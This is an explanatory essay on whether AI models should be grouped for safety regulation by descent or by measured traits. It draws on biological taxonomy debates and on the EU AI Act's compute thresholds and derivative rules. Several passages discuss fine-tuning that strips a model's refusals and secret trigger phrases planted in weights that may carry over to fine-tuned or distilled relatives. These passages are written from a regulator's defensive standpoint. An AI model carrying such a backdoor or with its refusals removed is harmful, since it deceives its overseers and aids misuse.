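# Classifying AI Models by Descent or by Measured Traits for Safety Governance

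## The biologists' dispute and how AI models descend from one another

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. Developers make most models from earlier ones, so a popular model can have hundreds or thousands of relatives, ranging from near copies to heavily changed versions.

Suppose a tester finds that a model gives usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, or writes sabotaged code whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. A regulator then has to decide which other models to treat as sharing that hazard. Nobody can test them all. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, held over 1.5 million in early 2025 and was gaining more than 100,000 a month, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). A recall, a restriction or a passed test therefore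 has to cover a group of models, most of which nobody has examined, and somebody has to decide which models belong to that group.

AI models can be classified by lineage or by traits. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which its trained weights derive. Its traits are its measurable properties, including capabilities (what it can do) and tendencies (what it is inclined to do). The two methods often produce the same groups because related models tend to be alike. The hard cases are models that differ sharply from their parent or closely resemble an unrelated model. Biologists spent much of the later twentieth century arguing over similar cases among organisms.

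### Birds, crocodiles and lizards

Charles Darwin convinced many biologists that species share ancestors. How the family tree should bear on the naming of groups was another matter. For roughly a century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021), specialists relied on their own judgement about which likenesses pointed to shared ancestry. From the late 1950s rival programmes formed, each with its own idea of what a biological group is, and the quarrel grew heated enough for the philosopher David Hull to title a chapter on it "Systematists at War". (Systematics is the study of the diversity of living things and their relationships.)

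The standard example is whether to group crocodiles with lizards or with birds. Crocodiles resemble lizards in being scaly, cold-blooded and featherless. But they share a more recent common ancestor with birds than with lizards, so they are more closely related to birds.

Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath's 1963 textbook of numerical taxonomy set out the approach now known as phenetics, which groups organisms by overall similarity and ignores descent. The biologist scores every organism on many characters, weights them equally, computes how similar each pair of organisms is across all the characters, and uses the resulting clusters as the groups. With most lists of visible characters, this method groups the crocodile with the lizard rather than with the bird.

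Sokal and Sneath accepted evolution but argued that biologists seldom knew ancestry well enough to base a classification on it. Even ten species allow over 34 million possible trees. The pheneticists said that biologists often chose between rival trees based on the specialist's standing, whereas anyone could repeat a clustering procedure and get the same result. They also considered the usual reasoning circular, because biologists inferred the tree from traits they took to be inherited from a shared ancestor, then used the tree to determine which traits those were.

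Willi Hennig, a German entomologist whose *Phylogenetic Systematics* appeared in English in 1966, took the opposite approach. His school, cladistics, accepts a group above the species level only if it is a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Crocodiles and birds are grouped together because they belong to a clade that excludes lizards. "Reptiles" in the everyday sense are not a clade, because the group includes the common ancestor of lizards and crocodiles but leaves out birds, which also descend from it. By this rule, birds are dinosaurs, and biologists should either count them as reptiles too or stop using "reptiles" as a group.

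Cladists explained that crocodiles and lizards both have scales because the ancestor of the whole group had them. Two species that have each kept an ancestral trait need not be closely related, and a method that counts every similarity equally will wrongly group them as close relatives. Philosophers added a more basic objection, that "overall" similarity has no definite meaning until somebody has chosen which traits to compare. Hennig called the circular process "reciprocal illumination": biologists check each character against the tree that the other characters suggest, and use the tree to find characters they have misread.

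Pheneticists and cladists were both attacking the established school of evolutionary taxonomy, which George Gaylord Simpson (1961) and Ernst Mayr (1969, 1974) developed. It uses descent but lets a branch that has changed greatly stand apart. Mayr accepted that birds came from reptiles and that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but he still grouped crocodiles with lizards because birds had acquired many new adaptations. He thought a classification that ignored so large a change left out something biologists need to know. The tree does not show how much change is enough to separate a branch, so the method depends on the specialist's judgement, which both groups of critics had hoped to eliminate.

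Mayr and the pheneticists could classify the crocodile the same way for different reasons, while Mayr and Hennig could agree on every branch of the tree and still draw different groups on it. Mayr and Hennig disagreed about how to define groups rather than about the facts. For example, "birds are dinosaurs" and "birds came from dinosaurs" describe the same history, and the choice between them depends on what one wants to use a group's name for.

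Cladistics largely won on that question. A biologist who names a group above the species level today almost always means a clade, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the usefulness of clades for explanation and inference. Mammals, for example, all have mammary glands, hair and three small bones in the middle ear because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Shared descent also supports inferences. Mice and platypuses have mammary glands while birds and lizards do not, so the glands arose after the mammals' line split from the birds' and before the platypus's line split from that of the other mammals. Someone who finds a new species of mammal can also expect it to have the ear bones before looking for them. Birds and bats could be grouped as "flying vertebrates", but flight arose separately in each, and no branch of the tree contains only the two of them. A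 discovery about bats therefore gives little reason to expect the same in birds, except perhaps where it relates to flying.

The evidence about descent also got much better, which weakened the pheneticists' complaint. In 1967 Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash built a tree from the sequences of one protein, cytochrome c. It put turtles closer to birds than to snakes, which they listed as an anomaly. The great majority of molecular studies since, including the largest ones on whole genomes, have also put turtles closer to birds.

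Although cladistics largely won the dispute, some botanists and others who need to tell very similar species apart still use phenetic methods. Bacteriologists keep some names for groups that are not clades, because renaming a pathogen can cause fatal misunderstandings. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein has argued that classification hardly matters once biologists can reason directly from the evolutionary tree.

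### Where a likeness comes from

Much of the dispute arises because likeness has several sources. Gnoli's *Genealogical classification* lists three, taken from the linguist Merritt Ruhlen: common origin, borrowing and convergence. French shares structures with Latin because it comes from Latin. A language may also borrow a structure from a neighbour through contact between their speakers, or converge on a grammar like another language's without such contact, under similar outside pressures.

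Biologists make the same distinctions under other names. A homology is a likeness due to common ancestry. A bat's wing and a human's arm are homologous because they share an inherited underlying structure, although they do different jobs. Convergence is a likeness that arose separately in unrelated lines. Gnoli's example is the wings of bats and aeroplanes, which look alike because both must satisfy the laws of aerodynamics. Borrowing also happens in nature. Bacteria that touch can exchange pieces of their genomes, sometimes with very distant relatives, and plant species quite often hybridise. Descent from more than one parent is called reticulation. It turns a family tree into a network, so the trees in biology textbooks, whose branches split and never fuse, are an idealisation.

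In 1959, the biologist Julian Huxley contrasted the clade with the grade, a group united by a shared level or way of functioning, regardless of descent. Reptiles, in the everyday sense, are a grade, and so are flying animals. All AI models that can find and exploit a software flaw without help would also be a grade.

These sources of likeness matter to the regulator because they support different guesses about traits nobody has measured. If two things are alike through common origin, they probably share many other traits too, since their ancestor passed on everything at once. If the likeness comes from borrowing, they may share only what was borrowed. If it comes from convergence, the safest guess is that they share only the trait that the common pressure produced.

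### How one model comes from another

A model's history begins with pretraining. The developer starts with random weights and has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which is the root of any family of models derived from it.

Training on the same text does not make two base models relatives. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between two models' weights as an angle, which is 0 for models that are the same in every respect that affects their output and close to 1.57 (a right angle, in radians) for models with no shared history. Ritch applied this measure to two public training runs of a small language model, Pythia-410M. The runs began at distance 0 and used nearly identical text. By step 4,000 they were 1.46 apart, and by the end, at step 143,000, they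 were 1.55 apart, almost as far as models with no shared history.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. It usually takes far less data than pretraining and has a particular aim, such as making the model follow instructions, write in a certain style, or stop refusing harmful requests. Repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines this as a tree with a pretrained model at the root, in which every other model has exactly one parent, from whose weights its training began. A variant that takes less computation leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to be used with them. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, people who adapt newer generative models such as Meta's Llama 3 overwhelmingly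 use adapters.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of two models of the same shape. Ritch tried this on two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the half-and-half merge was about 0.14 from each parent, the equal distance one would hope for. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) assembled 143 models descended from one base model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and had to label each one as fine-tuned (one parent) or merged (several), with a leftover category for base models and models with incomplete parentage records. Hobbyists also splice layers from one model into another, or compute what fine-tuning changed in one model and add that difference to a second.

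Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning removes whole parts of the model. A compressed model can be nearly the same as the original. Ritch found that storing Qwen3-1.7B's weights in 8 bits each moved it only 0.020 from the original, but storing them in 3 bits moved it 0.528, roughly thirty times as far as a hundred steps of fine-tuning did. Fine-tuned, merged, and compressed models are all derivatives, meaning models made by changing an existing model's weights.

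In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights; a paid account is enough. The student learns to answer like the teacher, but training starts from the student's existing weights, so by weights it descends from its own base model and not from the teacher. In Ruhlen's terms, distillation is borrowing. A method that compares only models' outputs will tend to classify the student and teacher as related, a criticism Ritch makes of output-based measures of lineage in general. One such measure, PhyloLM, placed unrelated models from the same laboratory closer together than models from different laboratories because they behave alike, whereas Ritch's comparison of weights classified both kinds of pair as independent.

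Real models combine these routes, which blurs the categories. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning the larger Llama-3.1-8B and then training the pruned model through a long distillation. It is a derivative by any definition, since Meta started from the parent's weights. Yet Ritch measured a distance of 1.565 between the two models, so the later training had nearly erased the trace of descent, at least as far as this instrument can detect.

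Training on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, makes a model's descent even harder to trace. When one model wrote all of the text, this is distillation. But a developer may also buy a collection written by a dozen models, or gather text from the web, which is now full of machine writing. A model trained on such text has borrowed from others, and possibly nobody, including its developer, could say which ones or how much.

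Real model families can be large and lopsided. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One modest family in their data descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

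### Where the comparison with biology fails

Reading those family trees as a biologist would works up to a point. Laufer and colleagues found that models from one family resemble each other more than models picked at random, and that the resemblance fades with distance on the tree. But they also found that siblings are, on average, more alike than parents and children. Random changes would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a parent and its child differ by one set of changes and two siblings differ by two. The likely explanation is that people who fine-tune the same base model mostly want similar things from it, so they change it in similar ways.

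Laufer and colleagues measured those likenesses by comparing the text of the models' public records (task, language, licence and so on), and two fine-tuned models can have near-identical records for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Developers, for example, moved from restrictive to permissive licences over successive generations, sometimes in conflict with the parent model's terms. The underlying point hardly depends on these statistics, though, because a developer chooses traits deliberately and can remove or add one in a single step, whereas natural selection has to work with whatever variation arises. Gnoli reports a similar finding from the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who applied evolutionary-tree methods to a personal collection of cornets and noticed that wholly new inventions can appear suddenly in made objects, unlike in organisms.

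A model can also have several parents if it is made by merging others. Biology has hybrids and bacteria that swap genes, so the difference is one of degree, but merging makes the definition of a clade harder to apply. If someone merges a descendant of A with a descendant of B, the result belongs to both A's clade and B's, and the two clades overlap without either containing the other, which cannot happen on a tree. Researchers have mostly set this problem aside. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they measured family resemblance so that they could work with a tree, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes one parent per model and no missing generations. A regulator can't leave merged models out, because they are on the market with the rest.

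The last difference helps regulators, because the ancestor of a family of AI models is a file that somebody may well have kept. Anyone who has the file can run it, test it and compare its weights with those of a supposed descendant, though if the developer never published the weights, that may be only one company. Biologists, by contrast, must use fossils and living animals to infer what the long-dead common ancestor of birds and crocodiles was like. The ancestor of a family of AI models is also often still in use, so it needs regulating too.

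### Four invented models

A made-up example shows how much the two ways of grouping models can differ. Four models have scores from 0 to 10 on cyber skill, biology knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. A model's list of scores is its capability profile, though the refusal score measures a tendency rather than a capability.

| Model | How its developer made it | Cyber | Biology | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
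| P | pretrained, then trained to refuse | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| P1 | fine-tuned from P | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Q | pretrained separately from P | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| S | made by training Q on P's outputs | 7 | 6 | 9 |

With each row of scores treated as a point in space, the straight-line distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each score. The distance from P to Q is √(4² + 3² + 0²) = 5. The full set of distances, rounded to one decimal, is as follows.

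| | P | P1 | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| **P1** | 8 | 0 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| **Q** | 5 | 9.4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **S** | 1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0 |

A pheneticist would pair P with S, at distance 1, then add Q and finally P1, even though P1 is the only one whose weights come from P. A cladist would group the models by where their weights came from, pairing P with P1 and Q with S. A taxonomist who followed Mayr would accept the cladist's tree but might still put P1 in a class of its own, reasoning that a fall in refusal from 9 to 1 is as important a change in this family as the evolution of flight was in birds.

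Without the refusal score, P and P1 are at distance 0, S is at distance 1 from both, and Q is at least 4.5 from everything. The new cluster of P, P1 and S is a grade, a group of three models with about the same dangerous knowledge, one of which got it by borrowing. The models are the same, and only the list of tests has changed. Reweighting a test can also shift the groups. If the refusal score is multiplied by a fraction *w*, P1 is 8*w* from P, so P's nearest neighbour is P1 when *w* is below one eighth and S when *w* is above it.

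The scores also cannot show how S came to resemble P. If a third company had pretrained S from scratch, with no contact with P, and S had scored the same 7, 6 and 9, the resemblance would be convergence, and the table would be the same.

When a tester finds a hazard in P, which other models a regulator should suspect depends largely on the hazard. If P knows enough biology to help somebody make a weapon, P1 and S probably do too, and P1 is the most worrying of the three because it will seldom refuse. If somebody has planted a secret trigger phrase in P's weights, the regulator should check P1 first. S learned from P only through its answers, so whether the trigger could reach S depends on what those answers contained and on how much a student model picks up from its teacher besides plain content. If the trigger had been planted in Q before the distillation, the regulator should check S first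 rather than P1, even though S's scores are much closer to P's than to Q's.

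## What current AI rules sort models by

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires officials to decide which models belong in the same class and which versions count as one model. Its definitions sort general-purpose models by capability, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating them on that basis. In practice, a company mostly determines its model's class by adding up the computation used to train it, and that total depends partly on the model's descent.

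The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

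Much of the detail comes from the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that enforces these duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026.

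The EU has since amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and cut paperwork for smaller firms. The amended Act keeps the compute threshold in the articles that classify general-purpose models, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

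### Ability in the definition, computation in the test

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is a grade in Huxley's sense, because the definition doesn't depend on ancestry. Applying it requires deciding which tasks count and how many are enough, and the European Commission concluded that it could not feasibly draw up a list. The pheneticists had the same trouble deciding which traits to count, and how many, when they measured "overall" similarity.

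The Commission therefore uses a stand-in. It expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total for a model is its training compute. For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

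C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. One of the Commission's unnamed example models has 3.8 billion weights and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold. Another has 600 million weights but trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10²³ operations, just over it. The Commission would therefore expect the smaller model, but not the larger one, to be general-purpose.

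The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and left open the possibility of using benchmarks later. It also lets a model's abilities override the compute threshold in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is ten times over the threshold and generates text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for a model that only sharpens images or writes songs. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks.

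Using compute as a proxy in this way seems sensible, at least for easy cases such as a transcription model, which obviously does only one thing. It is much less clear how anyone would notice a small model that was surprisingly general, since its developer has a reason not to check carefully and officials would see nothing in the compute figure to make them investigate.

### The most advanced models

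The EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in its higher class, models with "systemic risk", if the model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing power in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training has finished.

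A provider may then argue that the model doesn't belong in that category. The European Commission expects evidence of the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. It also expects anything else that bears on capability, including the model's design, its size and how the developer prepared the data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

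A provider can't keep a model out of the class by citing its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model that is safe only because its developer added protections still poses the underlying risk, and that those protections belong in the developer's plan for managing it. For the four invented models, this amounts to dropping the refusal score from the table, which gives P and P1 an equal claim to be in the class. This choice is reasonable because someone with the weights can often train the refusals away, as P1's maker did. But it also means you can't tell from a model's membership in the class how it responds to requests for help with a weapon.

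The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a relative standard that rises as the best models improve, so whether a model meets it depends partly on what other companies have built.

Compute is not the only way in. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, in the Osborne Clarke text, has seven criteria for this:

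- the number of parameters (weights);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and other tests of ability, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there have access to the model;
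- the number of registered end-users.

The list mixes traits with facts about how a model was made and how many people use it. None of its seven criteria concerns the model's parent. If a tester found a dangerous ability in one model, the Commission could not designate its fine-tuned relatives because of shared descent alone. It would have to justify each designation by that model's own capabilities or impact, although a shared parent would be a reason to examine them.

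The Act also expects the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. That work seems to be moving slowly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Without new indicators, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses 10²⁵ operations or if it has heavily modified somebody else's high-impact model.

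### How compute passes from parent to child

The Act's higher threshold applies to cumulative training compute. Most models start from earlier ones, so this total, unlike a model's size, depends on a decision about how much of the earlier models' training to count.

The European Commission largely counts a model's compute by tracing its weights. If a developer merges existing weights or starts training from them, the compute that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total. For example, if the parent model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the same developer trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which crosses the threshold even though neither stage would alone.

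With distillation, by contrast, the compute used to train the teacher does not count. Suppose P took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Q took 4 × 10²⁴. The maker of S uses 10²² operations to have P write answers and another 10²² to train Q on them. If the answers are not publicly accessible, the maker must count the compute used to generate them, including any it discarded. S's total is then 4.02 × 10²⁴, under half the threshold. If the Commission also counted the teacher's training, the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁵, and S would be in the higher class with P.

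On the invented scores, S is nearly as capable as P, but its own training compute is too low to put it in the same class. The Commission could still designate S based on its test results once someone had run the tests. If the count included the teacher's training, a tiny model that had learned from P only how to summarise letters would be assigned P's 3 × 10²⁵ operations and put in the same class as P. Neither count measures how much of the teacher's ability reached the student, which is what matters here.

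The maker of S does not have to count the compute used to generate the answers if they come from a publicly accessible collection. The Commission allows this because such text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Anyone tracing borrowed traits faces the same difficulty.

When models are merged, applying even a numerical compute threshold can require knowing their ancestry. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, two fine-tuned versions each took a further 10²³, and someone averages the weights of those two versions. The merged model's total is 6.2 × 10²⁴ if the shared base counts once, but 1.22 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, if it counts once for each parent. The Commission requires the sum to include the training compute behind merged weights but does not address parents with a common ancestor. Counting the base once seems the better reading, since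 it was trained only once, but a regulator can apply that reading only if it knows that the parents share a base.

Providers may also use any estimation method that is accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore have a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### One model or two, depending on who changes it

Regulators also have to decide when a changed model becomes a different model. The European Commission says a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", and it counts everything the original provider then does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil, quantize and merge models as they go along, which makes it hard to say where one model stops and the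 next starts.

This is classification by descent, with the pretraining run as the root. This has practical advantages. The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing the model throughout its life, so the provider cannot rely on a test of the first version for all later ones. The provider must also keep the documentation up to date, but does not have to start again with each release. However, the Commission treats two versions as one model even if they behave very differently.

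The Commission's guidelines do not clearly settle whether Llama-3.2-1B is a separate model from Llama-3.1-8B. Meta pruned it from the larger model and then retrained it at length. Since Meta did this work itself, downstream of the original pretraining, the two would seem to count as one model. But the guidelines describe a large pretraining run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities, and one could argue that the long retraining was such a run and produced a new model. The guidelines give no figure for "large", so it is less clear than it seems where a model family begins.

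The Commission uses a different test when someone other than the original provider modifies a general-purpose model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". This is a test of traits, but the Commission again uses compute as a proxy. Modifiers should expect to become providers if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

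The Commission made this threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models equally. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and further training on d tokens takes about 6 × N × d, so the ratio is d/D regardless of the model's size. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, an outsider who retrains all the weights in the ordinary way reaches the threshold at about 5 trillion. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

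The one-third test applies only to outsiders, so whether a change creates a new model can depend on who makes it. Suppose a model P took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and someone trains it with a further 1.2 × 10²⁵. If P's developer does this, or hires a contractor to do it, P is still the same model. If an unconnected company does the same to a copy of the weights, it has used 40% of the original compute, which is over the one-third threshold, and it becomes the provider of a new model, even though the two resulting files could be identical. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them made the change. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

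This is odd as a classification but makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility. P's developer already has duties for P, so calling the new version a separate model would add little except paperwork. The outsider has no duties until somebody imposes them. But the rules use the word "model" both to classify systems and to assign responsibility. A biologist who grouped P with every version its developer had made, but left out those that others had changed heavily, would have a group like the everyday "reptiles", which leaves out birds. Descendants would be excluded because of who owned them rather than because of their traits.

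When an outside developer modifies a model with systemic risk enough for the result to count as a new model, the European Commission classifies the new model by descent. It presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities because its parent did. The developer must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk. If the parent is an ordinary general-purpose model, the developer need only document the modification and the data used for it.

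### Small changes with large effects

The compute-based test works poorly when a small amount of training changes something important. For example, the fine-tuning that removed most of P's refusals to make P1 might take a tiny fraction of 1% of P's compute. P1's maker is therefore not a provider under the one-third test, but there is at least an argument that it should be one under the underlying test, which considers whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk.

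The Commission's documents differ slightly on when modifying a model makes a developer its provider. The guidelines treat using a third of the original compute as only an "indicative" threshold and always require a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is blunter, stating that developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A hobbyist who read the FAQ would reasonably conclude that removing a model's refusals creates no duties under this part of the Act.

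The developer of P may still be responsible for P1. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how much a larger modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should account for them when assessing P. That is a reasonable expectation when the change is as predictable as removing refusals. It seems much harder to meet when someone plants a secret trigger phrase, because P's developer may never learn that the altered copy exists.

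Small changes can also add up. Five companies could modify P in turn, each using a fifth of P's original training compute and passing the result to the next. Together they would use as much compute as P's developer did, but none would reach the one-third threshold. The Commission could still step in under its case-by-case approach, but none of the companies would have a reason to notify it under the one-third test.

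If an outside company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission replaces the usual threshold of a third of that compute with a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. A third of P's compute is 10²⁵ operations, so a company that adds 5 × 10²⁴ is well below the threshold if P's developer has published the figure. If the developer has kept it secret and it can't be estimated, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

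The Act's annex on technical documentation, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, covers a model's design, number of parameters, training process, data sources and training compute. It has no separate entry for the parent model, from which training began. A full account of the training process would presumably identify the parent, but the provider has to give that account to officials only when they ask for it. Many providers of open-source models don't have to keep the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

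### Comparison with other companies' models

Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research, as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and pointed providers to the code instead. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final version from July 2025.

Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security promise to protect their most advanced models against theft. The promise does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anybody can download. This exemption compares models only by their traits, so it can apply even if the two models come from different companies and share no ancestor. It probably exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

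The exemption assumes that one can rank models by capability, which is easy only when one model is worse at everything. If the downloadable model scored 7 for cyber skill and 7 for biology, Q, with 3 and 4, would be inferior on both. A model with 3 and 9 would be weaker in cyber skill but stronger in biology. If someone averaged the scores, that model would rank lower, at 6 against 7, and its developer could leave it poorly guarded even though it scored higher in biology than any publicly available model. A cautious reading would exempt a model only if it were inferior on every dangerous capability, but the sentence in the code doesn't settle the point. A model can also become exempt without changing, as soon as another company publishes a stronger one.

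The code is more flexible about paperwork. A company may write one safety report for several models if readers could not understand one model's assessment without referring to the others. This will often be true of a parent model and its fine-tuned versions, but it could also be true of unrelated models behind the same safeguards. Signatories also agree to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years after release. An investigator could use those records to trace how a model changed over time, but only within one company.

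| Rule | What it sorts by | Treatment of derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model (10²³ operations) | Compute and type of output, with actual ability deciding exceptional cases | An outsider's version brings new duties only after a significant change |
| Systemic risk, by presumption (10²⁵ operations) | Cumulative compute, open to challenge with evidence of ability | Compute behind inherited weights counts; a distillation teacher's training does not |
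| Systemic risk, by designation (Annex XIII) | Size, data, compute, test results and reach | No criterion based on ancestry |
| Life of a model | Descent from one pretraining run, within one provider | All of the provider's later versions are the same model |
| One-third test | Who made the change, and with how much compute | Above a third, an outsider becomes a provider and a parent's systemic-risk status carries over by presumption |
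| Exemption from the code's security commitment | Ability compared with downloadable models | Ancestry is irrelevant |

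## The case for grouping AI models by descent

Several of the EU's rules treat a derivative according to its parent, but specialists disagree about what makes one model the parent of another. Cisco, an American networking and security company, points out that one reviewer may label a pair of models "related" and another may label it "independent", both for defensible reasons. In 2026 it published the Model Provenance Constitution, a definition meant to settle such cases.

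### What counts as descent

By Cisco's definition, two models are related "if, and only if, a causal chain of weight derivation connects them". Each link in the chain must take one of these forms:

- direct descent, in which training starts from another model's trained weights, as in fine-tuning;
- distillation from a teacher model, which Cisco calls indirect descent;
- mechanical transformation, which changes or combines weights without training, as in quantization, pruning, merging or conversion to another file format;
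- an exact copy.

The links can follow one another in any order, so a quantized copy of a fine-tuned version of P still descends from P.

Cisco counts no other connection between models. Open LLaMA has the same architecture (the arrangement of a model's layers) and tokenizer (the tool that cuts text into tokens) as Meta's Llama-2, but Cisco treats the two as unrelated because Open LLaMA's developers trained it from scratch. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B also count as unrelated, although Meta made both and gave them the same name, because neither started from the other's weights. Cisco also excludes shared training data, a shared training objective and similar benchmark scores. Even two training runs that start from the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates the initial weights, count as unrelated. Ritch measured two Pythia runs that diverged almost completely, which supports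 that choice.

Cisco kept the definition narrow because, under a broader one, a licence claim against one model could extend to every model with the same architecture, and auditors would have to check many false matches. Hennig likewise did not define groups by similarity, though he still used it as evidence.

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link between two models: official documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent and the method, a direct check of the model files, or an outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Similar names and architectures are not enough. Statistically similar weights are not enough either, according to *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and VAIL, a company that compares models by their behaviour. If the evidence is unclear, Cisco labels the pair independent, because a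 mistaken link can lead directly to an accusation, whereas later audits may catch a missed link.

That default makes sense for licence disputes. It seems wrong for a hidden trigger phrase, where missing a link is the more harmful error and there may be no later audit. A regulator could instead accept weak evidence of descent as grounds for a test but require strong evidence for a recall. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' view that similarity can prompt further inquiry without proving ancestry.

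### Four arguments for descent

The most general argument for grouping models by descent is that a regulator who knows the parent model can make a reasonable guess about a derivative's traits, including those nobody has tested. A derivative made by fine-tuning starts with all of its parent's weights, and further training usually changes them only a little, so traits that nobody tried to change will probably survive.

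Researchers at the Japanese company NEC tested this in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, using benchmark scores from 2,934 public models. To predict whether a model would solve a problem, they took the share of its close relatives that had solved it, so if three out of four had, the prediction was 0.75. Across the whole range of models, these predictions had a correlation of 0.523 with the real results, where 1 would be perfect. A method that used a model's architecture, size and type instead of its relatives had a correlation of 0.256. A method that combined ancestry with patterns in the scores reached 0.579.

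Ancestry did less well within a single family. Among models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B, the relatives' average correlated with the real results at only 0.367, below the 0.460 of the method without ancestry. The correlation also varied by trait, from 0.612 for multistep reasoning to 0.175 for following instructions. These numbers are rough because the test set had only 18 models, but the NEC researchers' explanation is plausible: fine-tuning changes how a model follows instructions much more than what it knows. Refusal of harmful requests probably behaves like instruction-following, since developers add it by fine-tuning and others remove it the same way. If so, descent would predict P1's knowledge of biology fairly well but would be a bad guide to whether P1 will share it.

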